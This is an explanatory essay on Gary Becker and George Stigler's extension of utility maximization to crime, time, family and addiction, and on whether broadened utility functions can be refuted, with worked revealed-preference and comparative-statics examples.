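# Stable preferences, economic imperialism and the charge that broadened utility functions cannot be refuted

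## Utility functions, preferences and what makes a prediction testable

Economists usually explain behaviour by assuming that people choose the option they rank highest among those open to them. For a long time they applied this assumption mostly to markets, to explain what households buy, how much firms produce and what wage a worker accepts. From the 1950s the American economist Gary Becker, joined later by George Stigler, extended it to crime, family life, habit and addiction. They held people's preferences fixed and looked for changes in prices or incomes, often hidden ones, to explain changes in behaviour. Their work became a leading example of what people call economic imperialism, the use of economic models to explain subjects that had belonged to other social sciences.

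Critics objected to the logic of broadened utility functions as well as to economists' move into other fields. If a theorist may add a new cost or source of satisfaction whenever people do something unexpected, the theory will fit any behaviour and so explain none of it. A version of this objection has since appeared in debates about advanced artificial intelligence, where some writers predict what a powerful system would do by treating it as a maximizer, and others answer that any behaviour can count as maximizing. Whether the objection succeeds in a given case depends largely on what the theorist specified before observing the behaviour.

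### Utility, budgets and hidden prices

In economics, a person's preferences are a ranking of options, and a utility function assigns each option a number so that preferred options get higher numbers. If someone prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, their preferences can be represented by a utility function that assigns 3 to tea, 2 to coffee and 1 to water. The numbers 300, 7 and 1 would work just as well, since only the order matters. The ranking doesn't have to reflect pleasure or selfishness, so a person who ranks giving money away above spending it has a utility function too.

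The budget constraint is the limit on what a person can have. If apples are $1 a kilo and pears are $2, a shopper with $10 can buy ten kilos of apples, five of pears, or any mixture that costs no more than $10. The opportunity cost of an option is the value of the best alternative the person gives up by taking it. In this shop, the opportunity cost of a kilo of pears is two kilos of apples. The opportunity cost of a free concert is $80 for someone who would otherwise have earned $80 that evening.

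Many things people want have no market price. Economists call the cost of getting one more unit of such a thing its shadow price. If a home-cooked dinner needs $8 of ingredients and an hour of work from a cook who could have earned $20 in that time, its shadow price is $28. If the cook's wage rises to $30, the shadow price rises to $38, even though the ingredients still cost $8. Becker's programme relies heavily on shadow prices.

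Predicting how choices change when a price changes is called comparative statics. The analyst works out the best option before and after the change and compares the two. The cook with the higher wage should cook less at home, provided that being richer does not itself create a taste for more home cooking. Paul Samuelson's *Foundations of Economic Analysis* (1947) supplied the mathematical tools for deriving such predictions, and Backhouse (2015), in *Revisiting Samuelson's Foundations of Economic Analysis*, credits the book with defining how most economists did theory for decades.

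Some of these predictions are far from obvious. In his Nobel lecture, *Maximum Principles in Analytical Economics* (1970), Samuelson considered a firm that buys many inputs and maximizes profit. If the price of one input rises while the others stay the same, the firm must buy less of that input. If a rise in the price of fertilizer always leads the firm to buy more caviar, then a rise in the price of caviar must lead it to buy more fertilizer. Samuelson could predict this without ever observing what happens when the price of caviar rises. Maximization alone does not guarantee that consumers buy less of a good when its price rises, because the price rise also makes them poorer. Samuelson's example was the Irish peasant who lives mainly on potatoes. When potatoes become more expensive, he may have to give up better food and buy more potatoes.

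### A shopper whom no utility function fits

Samuelson recalled that before the mid-1930s, utility theory was close to becoming a "sterile tautology". Economists asserted that people maximize their satisfaction and, when pressed, replied that people would not have acted as they did unless it maximized their satisfaction. Samuelson wanted refutable hypotheses about prices and quantities. While arguing with one of his teachers at Harvard, he thought of one that could be tested with only two purchases.

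On Monday apples cost $1 a kilo and pears cost $2, and a shopper spends $10 on five kilos of pears. On Tuesday the prices have swapped, and she spends $10 on five kilos of apples. On each day she could have bought five kilos of the other fruit for $5.

On Monday, in other words, she could have taken the apples and still had $5 for more fruit, and she took the pears. If she prefers more fruit to less, she must rank (0,5) strictly above (5,0). Tuesday's purchase implies the reverse:

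Monday: U(0,5) > U(5,0)
Tuesday: U(5,0) > U(0,5)

No assignment of numbers satisfies both lines, so no utility function that ranks more fruit above less fits both purchases. In the revealed-preference test, a purchase reveals a preference for the chosen bundle over every other bundle the buyer could have afforded. The buyer fails the test if these preferences form a cycle in which at least one preference is strict.

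Samuelson's version of 1938 compared bundles two at a time. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, traces the line from there to Hendrik Houthakker, who in 1950 added the further restrictions that made it equivalent to ordinary utility theory, and to Sydney Afriat, who in 1967 showed how to build a utility function from a finite list of purchases. Afriat's theorem, as Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) set it out in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, is that a finite set of purchases fits a continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function exactly when it contains no such circle. The absence of circles is therefore everything that this kind of maximization implies about the data. To check it, one looks for a number u and a positive number λ for each purchase such that, for every pair of purchases s and t with prices p and bundles x,

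u_s ≤ u_t + λ_t p_t · (x_s − x_t).

For the fruit shopper, the two cross-comparisons both equal 5 − 10 = −5. The conditions are u_Tue ≤ u_Mon − 5λ_Mon and u_Mon ≤ u_Tue − 5λ_Tue. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −5(λ_Mon + λ_Tue), which is impossible when both λs are positive.

This test depends on two assumptions, which the theorist had to make before seeing what fruit the shopper bought. The first is that more is better. Without it, as Dziewulski and colleagues point out, a utility function that gives every bundle the same number fits any purchases. The second is that the shopper had the same ranking on both days. If the shopper's tastes changed overnight, the two purchases would not contradict each other. Economists call the broader assumption stable preferences, meaning that basic preferences do not change over time and differ little between people. Some stability is needed for two purchases to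 conflict, even though the assumption can look naive about human beings.

Aguiar and Serrano (2018), in *Cardinal Revealed Preference, Price-Dependent Utility, and Consistent Binary Choice*, report that few people pass consistency tests in laboratory experiments and shop-scanner records where prices vary a good deal. Pass rates can be high in household surveys, but they attribute this to limited price variation, which gives people little chance to contradict themselves.

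A pass therefore means little unless we know how hard it was to fail. A standard measure of this, due to the game theorist Reinhard Selten, is the share of all possible behaviour that would pass. If the fruit shopper had picked a point at random on each day's budget line, she would have contradicted herself only one time in nine. Adding goods makes the test easier to pass. In a similar two-purchase example in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (Crawford and Tian, 2026), about 82% of possible choices pass with two goods and about 95% with three. Crawford and Tian prove that, for a fixed number of purchases and under mild conditions on prices, the share approaches 100% exponentially fast as goods are added. In simulations with price variation like that in American grocery data, random spending on 24 goods over ten purchases passes 99.96% of the time.

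The test rejects more random behaviour when the analyst assumes more about preferences. Suppose the 24 goods fall into three groups of eight, and a person's ranking within each group does not depend on what she buys from the other groups. Then at most 73% of random behaviour passes. With six groups of four, at most 7% passes.

### Monday's pears and Tuesday's pears

We can easily make the fruit shopper's choices consistent by counting pears bought at Monday's prices as a different good from pears bought at Tuesday's, and doing the same for apples. She then never faces the same option twice, so the contradiction disappears. We can even give her respectable-looking utility functions, in which more fruit is always better. On Monday, her utility is the kilos of apples plus three times the kilos of pears, so the five kilos of pears she bought score 15 and the ten kilos of apples she could have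 bought score 10. On Tuesday, the weights are swapped, and she maximizes utility on both days.

As Aguiar and Serrano note, economists established in the 1970s that a utility function can fit any data set if it may depend on prices without further restriction. A cruder way to fit any behaviour is a trivial rationalization, a utility function written after the fact that gives the highest value to whatever was done. For example, it can assign 1 to what the person did in the circumstances and 0 to everything else. Such a function fits the shopper's choices on Monday and Tuesday, but it can't predict what she will buy on Wednesday, when both fruits cost $1.50, because its values are assigned only after she has chosen.

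Finer descriptions of the options can be legitimate. Tibor Scitovsky suggested in 1945 that buyers may read a high price as a sign of quality, and if a shopper does so, expensive pears and cheap pears are different goods to her. Beck discusses a case from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, in which someone drinks coffee one day for the taste and tea the next to stay calm before an important meeting. Few people would call that inconsistent. Menu-dependent choice, where a person's ranking of two options changes with what else is on offer, raises the same issue. Finer descriptions become a problem when the theorist waits until after seeing the choice to decide which differences count.

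Broadened utility functions, which have arguments beyond goods and money, can be quite restrictive if the theorist specifies how the new argument enters. In *Revealed Price Preference*, Deb, Kitamura and colleagues (2018) study a consumer who likes goods and dislikes spending, so expenditure itself enters utility. The fruit shopper's choices refute this model too, although it is broader than the ordinary one. The pears she bought on Monday would have cost $5 less on Tuesday, so the model implies that she is better off at Tuesday's prices than at Monday's. The apples she bought on Tuesday would have cost $5 less on Monday, which implies the opposite.

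Aguiar and Serrano bring prices into the model differently. Their restriction forbids cycles in comparisons of how much more a buyer spends on the chosen bundle than an affordable alternative would have cost. The shopper's extra spending is $5 in each direction, which is a tie, so her choices satisfy the restriction. The model can still be refuted, and they give an example of three purchases that violate it. Paris and Caputo (2001), in *Comparative Statics of Money-Goods Specifications of the Utility Function*, study comparative statics when cash holdings and prices both enter the utility function. The refutable predictions are generally lost, but they return in altered form if a person's ranking of baskets of real goods is assumed to be independent of the cash and the prices.

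An assumption that rules out no behavior by itself can still be the basis of a model that rules out a great deal. The clearest case is reference dependence, the idea that people care about gains and losses relative to some benchmark as well as about what they end up with. Economists have used it to explain why New York cabdrivers seemed to work shorter hours on days when fares were good, proposing that drivers had a daily earnings target and tended to stop near it. *Meaningful Theorems* (Blow and Crawford, 2024) proves that reference dependence fits any pattern of demand if the analyst may choose the benchmarks freely. It becomes refutable when the analyst ties the benchmark to something observable, such as a driver's average daily earnings, and also assumes that preferences stay the same as long as the driver remains on the same side of each target. Both conditions are necessary, apart from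 a minor qualification to the second.

### Falsifiability and Lakatos's vocabulary

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific claim must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would conflict with it. *Choice and Market Design* (2021) calls a theory of choice falsifiable if some observable pattern of choices is inconsistent with it, and testable if there is also an effective way to find the inconsistency from the data alone. Afriat's inequalities provide such a method.

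Not every part of a theory has to meet this standard by itself. The proof that numbers can represent a ranking uses a technical axiom that no observation could refute. *The Model Theory of Falsification* (2022) reports the economist Itzhak Gilboa's argument that the axiom is acceptable precisely because it adds no empirical content and so does not restrict the theory. Also, no one tests a theory in isolation. An economist faced with the fruit shopper could give up maximization or suppose that Monday's apples were bruised. The second reply is ad hoc if it serves only to remove the conflict and has no further consequence that anyone could check.

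Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of science who built on Popper, thought we should judge a whole research programme over time. Ostapiuk (2026) summarizes his scheme in *The Unchanging Soul of Neoclassical Economics*. A programme has a hard core of assumptions that its followers will not give up whatever the evidence. A protective belt of auxiliary assumptions surrounds the core, and followers change these when a prediction fails so that the core survives. Lakatos thought every programme works this way and did not regard it as misconduct. He judged a programme by what these changes produce, calling it progressive if they predict new facts that are then found and degenerating if they only accommodate known failures.

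Economists took up the scheme in the 1970s, but many later lost enthusiasm for it. Ostapiuk mentions two reasons: they could not agree on what belongs in the hard core of any economic programme, and economics has few experiments in which to look for new facts. The second difficulty can sometimes be overcome, as the fruit shop shows. Suppose an economist keeps utility maximization as the hard core and adds to the protective belt the assumption that this shopper takes a high price as a sign of quality. So far the new assumption only explains what she did on Monday and Tuesday. But it also implies that if she tastes the fruit first and finds the expensive and the cheap equally good, she should stop paying extra. If she does stop, the change was progressive. The programme has started to degenerate if she keeps paying and the economist replies that she must enjoy the look of an expensive bag.

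## Becker's first extensions to crime, time and the family, 1957 to 1976

Nineteenth-century economists discussed human wants at length. Jeremy Bentham listed about fifteen basic kinds of pleasure and pain, including the pleasure of a good name and the pleasure of seeing someone one hates suffer. Nassau Senior thought the desire for distinction might be the most powerful human passion. Becker noted in *A Theory of Social Interactions* (1974) that economists stopped discussing these wants as they made the theory of demand more rigorous. They gave the household a utility function over the goods it bought and, as Lazear (1999) remarks in *Economic Imperialism*, generally left the study of its tastes to psychologists.

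This let economists fall back on a change in tastes whenever prices and incomes failed to explain something. In *The Economic Approach to Human Behavior* (1976), Becker complained that people had attributed the baby boom of the late 1940s and early 1950s to a renewed desire for large families, and the fall in births that began a few years later to a reluctance to be tied down with children. Neither explanation would have helped predict the next change. Becker had spent the previous two decades looking for explanations based on prices instead.

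### Prejudice with a price

Becker began by adding a taste for discrimination to employers' preferences. He turned his doctoral dissertation on discrimination against minorities into a book in 1957, and described its theory in his Nobel lecture, *The Economic Way of Looking at Behavior* (Becker, 1996). Economists had usually assumed that employers care only about how productive their workers are. Becker let them also care about race and sex, and measured the strength of their prejudice by how much they would pay to indulge it.

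Suppose a white and a black applicant are equally productive, and the going wage is $20 an hour for white workers and $17 for black workers. An employer who would pay up to $2 an hour to avoid black employees hires the black applicant, because that saves $3 an hour. An employer who would pay up to $4 hires the white applicant and gives up $3 an hour in profit. The wage gap therefore depends on both how much prejudice there is and how many jobs the less prejudiced employers can offer. If enough firms can specialize in employing black workers, the gap can be much smaller than the typical employer's prejudice.

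Because acting on the taste costs money, its effects should appear in a firm's accounts. If a bank lends to white applicants whenever it expects any profit, but to black applicants only when it expects at least $500, its loans to black borrowers should be more profitable, other things being equal. Becker criticized studies of mortgage lending for comparing rejection rates instead of profits, but he conceded that data on forgone profits are seldom available. Economists usually compare the earnings of workers with similar schooling and experience, which is a much less direct test of his theory.

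### Shoppers who choose at random

Critics had long complained that real people don't calculate as economists suppose. Becker replied in *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory* (1962) that, for some purposes, this doesn't matter. If a thousand shoppers each spend $10 on apples and pears by picking a random point on their budget lines, and apples cost $1 a kilo, each shopper will buy between zero and ten kilos of apples, and the average will be five. If apples cost $2 a kilo, nobody can buy more than five kilos, and the average falls to two and a half. Any one shopper may buy more apples after the price rise, but the group as a whole will almost certainly buy fewer.

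The result is similar for consumers who buy from habit. They keep buying the same basket until they can no longer afford it, and a rise in the price of apples is most likely to force a change on those who were buying a lot of them. Becker made a parallel argument about firms, which cannot run at a loss forever, however foolishly their owners behave. A higher price lets firms cover their costs at more levels of output, so even firms that choose their output at random will supply more on average.

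The statistician Cosma Shalizi thinks this paper is brilliant but disagrees with Becker about what follows from it. Becker had shown that the law of demand doesn't require utility maximization. In *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)*, Shalizi (2018) argues that it is strange to treat this as a reason for keeping the assumption. At the very least, economists can't cite a downward-sloping demand curve as evidence that shoppers maximize utility. The revealed-preference test is much stricter, since random shoppers sometimes fail it even when their combined demand slopes down.

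The proof also has a narrower reach than its title suggests. According to Langlois (2009) in *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction*, the economist Israel Kirzner objected that Becker had not got rid of rationality, because he still assumed that consumers take market prices as given. An essay at Econlib, an economics website, illustrates another limit with a mugging. If the victim chooses at random between opening his wallet and walking on, the mugger's threat makes no difference, because it changes the consequences of the victim's options but not the options themselves. Doubling the prison sentence for burglary likewise leaves people able to attempt one, so a theory of deterrence has to assume that burglars look ahead.

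### What an evening costs

In *A Theory of the Allocation of Time* (1965), Becker treated the household as a small factory. What people want, on this view, are commodities, his term for things like a night's sleep or an evening at the theatre, which they produce from market goods and their own time. If a unit of commodity i takes b_i units of goods at price p_i and t_i hours, and an hour of work pays w, then the full price of the commodity is

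π_i = p_i b_i + w t_i.

The household is limited by its full income, which in the simplest case is what it would have if its members worked every available hour. Someone with 100 available hours a week, a wage of $20 an hour and $200 a week of other income has a full income of $2,200 a week. They spend part of it on goods and forgo part of it by not working.

Suppose a novel costs $5 and takes five hours to read, while a night club costs $60 and takes two hours. Counting time at the wage, the full price for someone who earns $10 an hour is $55 for the novel and $80 for the night club. For someone who earns $40 an hour, it is $205 for the novel and $140 for the night club. The second person may therefore go out more and read less, even with the same tastes. Lazear uses this reasoning to explain why poorer people spend more of their leisure on basketball and television, and why women with high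 wages have fewer children, since raising a child takes a lot of time. Becker gave the everyday example of men who stopped going to the barber for a shave once safety and electric razors saved them the journey and the wait.

Becker's account implies that if two people have the same total income, but one earns it while the other lives on investments, the earner should choose fewer pastimes that take a lot of time, because only the earner gives up wages to enjoy them. This would not follow if people with high wages simply liked night clubs, as a critic could claim. Becker thought that economists could and should test his account's implication with household budget data, though he admitted that there had been little systematic testing of the theory so far. An outsider can also estimate the hidden price of an activity from a person's wage and the hours it takes.

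### The offender's calculation

Becker dated his interest in crime to a day when he was late for a student's oral examination and had to choose between a parking lot and an illegal space on the street. He weighed the chance and size of a fine against the price of the lot, parked on the street and did not get a ticket. In *Crime and Punishment*, Becker (1968) assumed that other offenders reason in much the same way. They differ from law-abiding people in the costs and benefits they face, rather than in their motives.

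Let Y be the gain from an offence, f the money equivalent of the penalty and p the chance of being punished. The offender's expected utility is

(1 − p)U(Y) + pU(Y − f),

and a person offends if this exceeds the utility of what they could earn honestly in the same time.

Suppose the gain from an offence is $1,000, the penalty f is $500 and the chance of punishment p is 40%. A risk-neutral person cares only about average income, which is $1,000 − 0.4 × $500 = $800. If honest work pays $795, that person commits the offence. If the chance of punishment rises by a quarter, to 50%, average income from the offence falls to $750 and the person chooses honest work. Raising the penalty by a quarter, to $625, has the same effect, since 0.4 × $625 is also $250. Only the product pf matters to a risk-neutral offender, so equal percentage changes in p and f deter equally.

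When the options are otherwise equal, the choice depends on the person's attitude to risk. For each attitude, the table gives the sure income that a person would value as much as the offence.

| Attitude to risk | Utility of income x | p = 40%, f = $500 | p raised to 50% | f raised to $625 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Averse | √x | $779 | $729 | $714 |
| Neutral | x | $800 | $750 | $750 |
| Seeking | x² | $837 | $791 | $810 |

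If honest work pays $795, the risk seeker gives up crime when the chance of punishment rises but not when the penalty rises. Someone who dislikes risk minds a heavier penalty more than a higher chance of punishment.

The reason is the shape of the utility function. A small percentage rise in p reduces expected utility in proportion to p[U(Y) − U(Y − f)], while the same percentage rise in f reduces it in proportion to pfU′(Y − f). Dividing both by pf gives the function's average slope between Y − f and Y in the first case, and its slope at Y − f in the second. If the function keeps getting steeper as income rises, the average slope is greater, so a rise in p deters more than the same percentage rise in f. Economists call this shape a preference for risk.

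Judges had long believed that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity. Becker cited early estimates by Smigel and Ehrlich, from state data on seven felonies, in which the probability of conviction (p) usually had a larger effect than the severity of punishment (f). He concluded that offenders prefer risk, at least over the range of punishments observed. He had no separate evidence of this preference, such as data on how offenders gamble, and inferred it from the behavior it was supposed to explain. If severity had had the larger effect, he could have concluded just as easily that offenders dislike risk.

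Becker's own account of prison suggests another explanation. He counted the cost of a sentence as the discounted sum of lost earnings and lost freedom, so later years count for less than early ones. At a discount rate of 10% a year, ten years in prison cost only about 1.6 times as much as five. Doubling sentences would therefore deter a risk-neutral offender less than doubling the chance of conviction (p), even though equal percentage changes in p and in the cost of punishment (f) still have equal effects. An economist who measures f by the length of the sentence could easily mistake this for a taste for risk.

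The model still had content, since it implies that crime should fall when either p or f rises, or when legal work pays better. If offenders have the inferred taste for risk, crime at the margin should also pay less than safer legal work, because people who enjoy risk will accept less for a risky job. That would be a good independent check if Y were money alone, but Becker defined it as income "monetary plus psychic". An economist who found burglars earning more than comparable workers could therefore suppose that burglary is unpleasant. Becker also put all other influences on crime, including a person's willingness to break the law, into a single variable he called a portmanteau.

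His main concern in the paper was policy. If offenders were risk neutral, a government could save money by hiring fewer police and raising penalties to keep pf the same, and it could go on doing this until hardly anyone was caught and those few were punished very severely. If offenders seek risk, the same policy increases crime, because each cut in p encourages more crime than the rise in f prevents. Becker calculated that society's losses are usually smallest where offenders prefer risk, and he noted that American practice appeared to fit. He thus put a lot of weight on the same estimates, using them both to infer criminals' attitudes to risk and to suggest that public policy was roughly rational.

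### The rotten kid

Becker turned to the family in *A Theory of Social Interactions* and brought back some of the wants that economists had dropped from demand theory. Suppose a father earns $80,000 and his grown son earns $20,000. The father cares about his son's welfare as well as his own, and would like the son to have 40% of their combined income. He gives the son $20,000, so the father spends $60,000 and the son $40,000.

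If the father's pay drops by $10,000 and the son's rises by the same amount, the father cuts his gift from $20,000 to $10,000 and each spends what he spent before. Each one's spending depends on the family's total income, whoever earns it. This holds only while the father wants to give. If each of them earns $50,000, the father would like to take $10,000 from his son, but he can't, so each spends his own $50,000.

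Becker called the giver the head of the family. His rotten kid theorem, a name he owed to the family of the economist Robert Barro, holds that when a head gives to every member, even selfish members gain from whatever raises the family's total income. Suppose an entirely selfish son can do something that costs him $5,000 and earns his father an extra $8,000. The family's income rises from $100,000 to $103,000, the father tops up his son's share to 40% of that, and the son ends up with $41,200, a gain of $1,200. If the son instead grabs $5,000 in a way that costs his father $8,000, his share falls to $38,800.

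The theorem holds only if the head is still giving money to everyone concerned after the action and wants to give a member more when the family becomes richer. The head must also be willing to let recipients spend the money freely. A father who cares about his son's education but not the son's pleasures may pay only for tuition, and the theorem can fail if he pays for more of it than the son would have bought. The father must also adjust his gift after seeing what the son has done, because a son who already has the money has no reason to behave.

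Altruism broadens the utility function, and Becker showed that the predictions depend heavily on how the theorist broadens it. The simplest approach is to treat a gift as one more good that the giver enjoys, like wine, but this does not predict how the gift changes when the recipient becomes richer. Becker put the recipient's consumption into the giver's utility function instead. In the example, if the father's pay rises by 10%, from $80,000 to $88,000, his gift rises by 16%, from $20,000 to $23,200. If the son's pay rises by $8,000 instead, the gift falls to $15,200.

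Becker extended this to charity, where he could cite evidence. Taussig estimated that in 1962 people with 1% more income gave between 1.3% and 3.1% more, depending on their income class. Schwartz's study of American giving from 1929 to 1966 supported Becker's other prediction, that people give less when recipients have more. The account that treats giving as a good like wine could accommodate both findings, but only with extra assumptions chosen to fit them.

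### Unseen costs

In *The Economic Approach to Human Behavior* (1976), Becker stated his method in general terms. It rests mainly on three assumptions, "used relentlessly and unflinchingly": maximizing behavior, market equilibrium and stable preferences. The stable preferences concern basic aspects of life such as health, prestige, sensual pleasure, benevolence and envy, so demand for oranges or medical care may change a great deal while these preferences stay the same. Becker believed the approach applied to all human behavior, including that of "patients or therapists, businessmen or politicians, teachers or students".

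Becker argued that when people pass up an opportunity that looks profitable, economists should postulate costs, "monetary or psychic", that make it unprofitable, even if outsiders cannot easily see them, rather than call people irrational or suppose that their values have shifted. He acknowledged that this completes the theory in an "almost tautological" way, and compared it to physicists postulating unobserved uses of energy to preserve the law of conservation of energy. He argued that what matters is whether a system "is completed in a useful way", and he thought his was, because stable preferences allowed economists to predict how people respond to changes.

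A family might refuse to spend $300 to insulate its attic, even though this would save $200 a year in heating. An economist who attributes the refusal to a psychic cost of $1,000 hasn't explained anything yet. If the economist adds that the cost is the trouble of clearing out the attic, then families with empty attics should insulate theirs, and an offer of free help with the clearing should persuade some of the others. Assuming stable preferences helps, because the economist can't then claim that the family disliked clutter less last year. But to make a prediction, the economist must still specify how large the cost is and what it is a cost of.

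Becker's own examples vary in how easily they could be refuted. He suggested that a heavy smoker may know the risks and judge the lost years not worth quitting for, so that most deaths are "to some extent 'suicides'". By itself, this explanation would fit any amount of smoking. But he also reported that the approach implies that people's health and their medical spending both rise with wages, while more education improves health and reduces medical spending. Wages and education might have had other effects, and he thought the available evidence agreed with these predictions. He claimed similar support for the prediction that, other things being equal, men with high wages marry women with low wages, though only after adjusting for the many married women who had no wage.

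Becker blamed economists for the approach's failures. It had shed little light on war, which he put down to "limited effort and not lack of relevance". When Broadway theatres set prices that left people waiting a long time for seats, he thought economists should admit that they did not know why the prices maximized profits, rather than accuse the owners of ignorance. He was treating maximization as what Lakatos called a hard core. This can be fruitful because it keeps economists looking for a reason when they might have given up, but it also means that no particular failure would have persuaded Becker that theatre owners make mistakes.

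Becker left one subject, how preferences form, to sociologists, psychologists and, above all, sociobiologists. Economists had contributed little to understanding it. A year later he and Stigler brought part of the subject back into economics by treating the effects of past experience as consumption capital, a stock that past consumption builds up or runs down.

### Economics without an invitation

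Stigler (1984) cheerfully accepted the charge of imperialism. He wrote in *Economics* that the field had been aggressive in taking up the central problems of neighboring disciplines, "and without any invitations". He counted four main conquests: law, history, politics, and the study of social behavior that Becker had created. Lazear counts as imperial any economics that goes beyond consumer choice, firms, explicit markets, the economy as a whole and the fields that grew directly out of these.

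Both men thought the expansion followed from the kind of theory economists had built. Lionel Robbins had defined economics in 1932 as the study of how people use scarce means that could serve different ends, and Stigler observed that this covers nearly every conscious act. The theory had also become more abstract. By 1907 Vilfredo Pareto could reduce an economic problem to goals and the obstacles to achieving them, which exist everywhere. Stigler thought economists took two generations to absorb this and then found it natural to apply the theory to marriage or legislation.

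Lazear attributes the success of economic imperialism to three habits: economists assume that people maximize, they require an equilibrium, and they ask about efficiency. Assuming maximization lets economists predict behavior in new situations, which sociologists can't do if their rules vary from case to case. To find an equilibrium, economists must work out how people's choices fit together. When an outcome is inefficient, they ask why people have not made the trades that would improve it. Lazear concedes that this rigor requires narrow assumptions, and that sociologists and anthropologists may be better at noticing what needs explaining.

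He also admits that when the evidence goes against maximization, economists re-examine the evidence or revise the theory, but almost never stop assuming that people maximize something, "even if the something is unorthodox". This is slightly at odds with his claim that economics produces refutable theories, because maximization belongs to the hard core, even though particular models can be refuted.

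Stigler took up the worry about tautology. He admitted that it would be easy to say that a drunk who wrecks his car has efficiently combined a taste for speed with a taste for liquor. In his view, economists avoid this by assuming that people are right on average about the consequences of their actions. People buy medicine to get well, for example, and not for the pleasure of buying it. The assumption rules out some behavior, since a medicine that everyone could see was useless should not keep selling. But it restricts only beliefs, so an economist can still say that the drunk judged his chances of a crash correctly and had whatever taste for speed would explain his driving.

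Stigler and Lazear also measured success differently. Lazear proposed a market test, which economics passes if other scholars adopt its methods or if economists take over the subject. Becker's work on the family does well by this standard. *Gary Becker's Contributions to Family and Household Economics* (Pollak 2002) describes his influence on the field as pervasive. Stigler asked whether economists explain and predict more with economic analysis than without it. This is the better question, because scholars can adopt a method for its elegance or because it is easy to publish with.

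Stigler expected the answer to be yes, but he acknowledged the gaps. Nobody had found a persuasive way to test Richard Posner's hypothesis that legal rules evolve to minimize the combined cost of damage and of reaching agreements, partly because nobody had produced a plausible rival to test it against. Economists could measure who gained from American farm subsidies, but had trouble explaining why the programs multiplied in the 1930s rather than earlier or later. Stigler had tried to find out who wanted the Sherman Act, the antitrust law of 1890, and why they had not wanted it sooner, but he admitted that he had not improved much on Homer, who often explained events by having the gods intervene.

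## Stigler and Becker's case for fixed tastes, 1977

The Latin saying *de gustibus non est disputandum* means that there is no arguing about tastes. People usually say it to end an argument in which neither side can persuade the other, such as whether oysters taste good. Stigler and Becker (1977) gave it a different meaning in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*. They proposed that tastes "neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people", so there is no more reason to argue about them than about the Rocky Mountains, which are the same for everybody and will still be there next year.

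Becker had already complained about economists who explained behavior by a change of taste. On the usual view, such an explanation ends the economist's work and leaves the problem to psychologists or anthropologists. Stigler and Becker wanted the economist to keep looking for another explanation. They called assumptions about changing or differing tastes "a convenient crutch" and claimed that these assumptions had not illuminated any significant behavior.

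Stigler and Becker described their thesis as "an assertion about the world, not a proposition in logic", and admitted that they could not prove it directly. They listed things they could not yet explain, including inflation and the rarity of polygynous families in modern societies. They thought economists should choose between the two views by which one produces more useful results. But on the last full page they called their hypothesis "trivial", because it only asserts that economists should apply standard economic logic as widely as possible. The paper therefore contains both a claim about the world, which could be false, and advice about where to look, which could only be unhelpful, so the two need different defenses.

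To make their case, they chose four kinds of behavior that seem to show tastes changing: addiction, custom, responses to advertising, and fashion.

### How practice makes music cheaper

The economist Alfred Marshall observed that the more good music people hear, the stronger their taste for it is likely to become. This looks like an exception to diminishing marginal utility, the rule that each extra unit of a good adds less satisfaction than the one before. Marshall saved the rule by saying it applies only while a person's tastes stay the same. Stigler and Becker thought the listener's tastes do stay the same, and her skill at appreciating music improves.

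They added human capital, meaning skill and training, to Becker's 1965 model of the household. The household maximizes

U(Z₁, …, Z_m), where Z_i = f_i(X_i, t_i, S, Y_i).

Here X_i stands for the market goods that go into commodity i, t_i for time, S for human capital and Y_i for any other inputs. A skilled person needs less time or fewer goods to make one more unit of a commodity, so skill lowers its shadow price.

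In the music example there are two commodities, music appreciation M and everything else Z. At age j,

M_j = M(t_j, S_j) and S_j = h(M_{j−1}, M_{j−2}, …, E_j),

where t_j is time spent on music, S_j is skill at appreciating it, and E_j is education and similar influences. The skill is the listener's consumption capital. Stigler and Becker called an addiction beneficial if past consumption raises S and harmful if past consumption lowers it.

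Suppose a listener earns $20 an hour and gets two units of appreciation from an hour of music. One more unit takes half an hour, which costs her $10 in lost wages. But it also makes her a slightly better listener. If the extra skill lets her enjoy the same amount of music with three minutes less listening in each of the next five years, it saves her $1 a year. At an interest rate of 5%, those savings are worth $4.33 today, so the unit really costs her $5.67. In general,

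π_j = w/MP_j − A_j,

where w is the wage, MP_j is the extra appreciation from another hour of music, and A_j is the value of the time saved later. To find A_j, one takes the skill that today's unit adds at each later age, works out how much listening time it could replace at that age without reducing appreciation, values the time at the wage, and discounts it:

A_j = w Σ_i [(∂M_{j+i}/∂S_{j+i}) ÷ (∂M_{j+i}/∂t_{j+i})] × (dS_{j+i}/dM_j) ÷ (1 + r)^i.

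The sum runs over the remaining years of life, and r is the interest rate.

As the listener ages, her growing skill lowers the price by making each hour more productive, but the price is also pushed up because she has fewer years left to use any skill she adds. If she gets four units from an hour by the end of her life, the price is $5, slightly below the $5.67 she faced when young. Stigler and Becker argued that the price would tend to fall while people are young, and for most of the analysis they assumed that it keeps falling. People then consume more music appreciation as they get older because its relative price has fallen. Near the end of life it may no longer be worth keeping the skill up, so Stigler and Becker expected addiction to music to be stronger among the young.

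### Less euphoria and more heroin

A skilled listener gets more out of each hour of music, so appreciation can rise without more hours of listening. Stigler and Becker treated heroin as the opposite case, in which each dose yields less as use continues. They supposed that people use heroin to produce a commodity called euphoria, and that past euphoria reduces the "euphoric capital" that helps produce more of it.

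A simple version, which ignores the effect of today's consumption on later skill, shows what follows. Let output equal skill S times the input, so that a unit of euphoria costs p/S when heroin costs p. Let the demand for euphoria have a constant elasticity e, which means that a 1% rise in its price reduces the amount consumed by about e%. Euphoria consumed is then proportional to (p/S)^(−e). Dividing by S gives the heroin needed to produce it, which is proportional to

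p^(−e) × S^(e−1).

The table shows what happens when a heroin user's S halves and a music lover's S doubles, if the prices of heroin and listening time stay the same.

| Input | Change in S | e | Price of commodity | Commodity consumed | Input used |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| Heroin | Halves | 0.5 | Doubles | −29% | +41% |
| Heroin | Halves | 2 | Doubles | −75% | −50% |
| Music | Doubles | 0.5 | Halves | +41% | −29% |
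| Music | Doubles | 2 | Halves | +300% | +100% |

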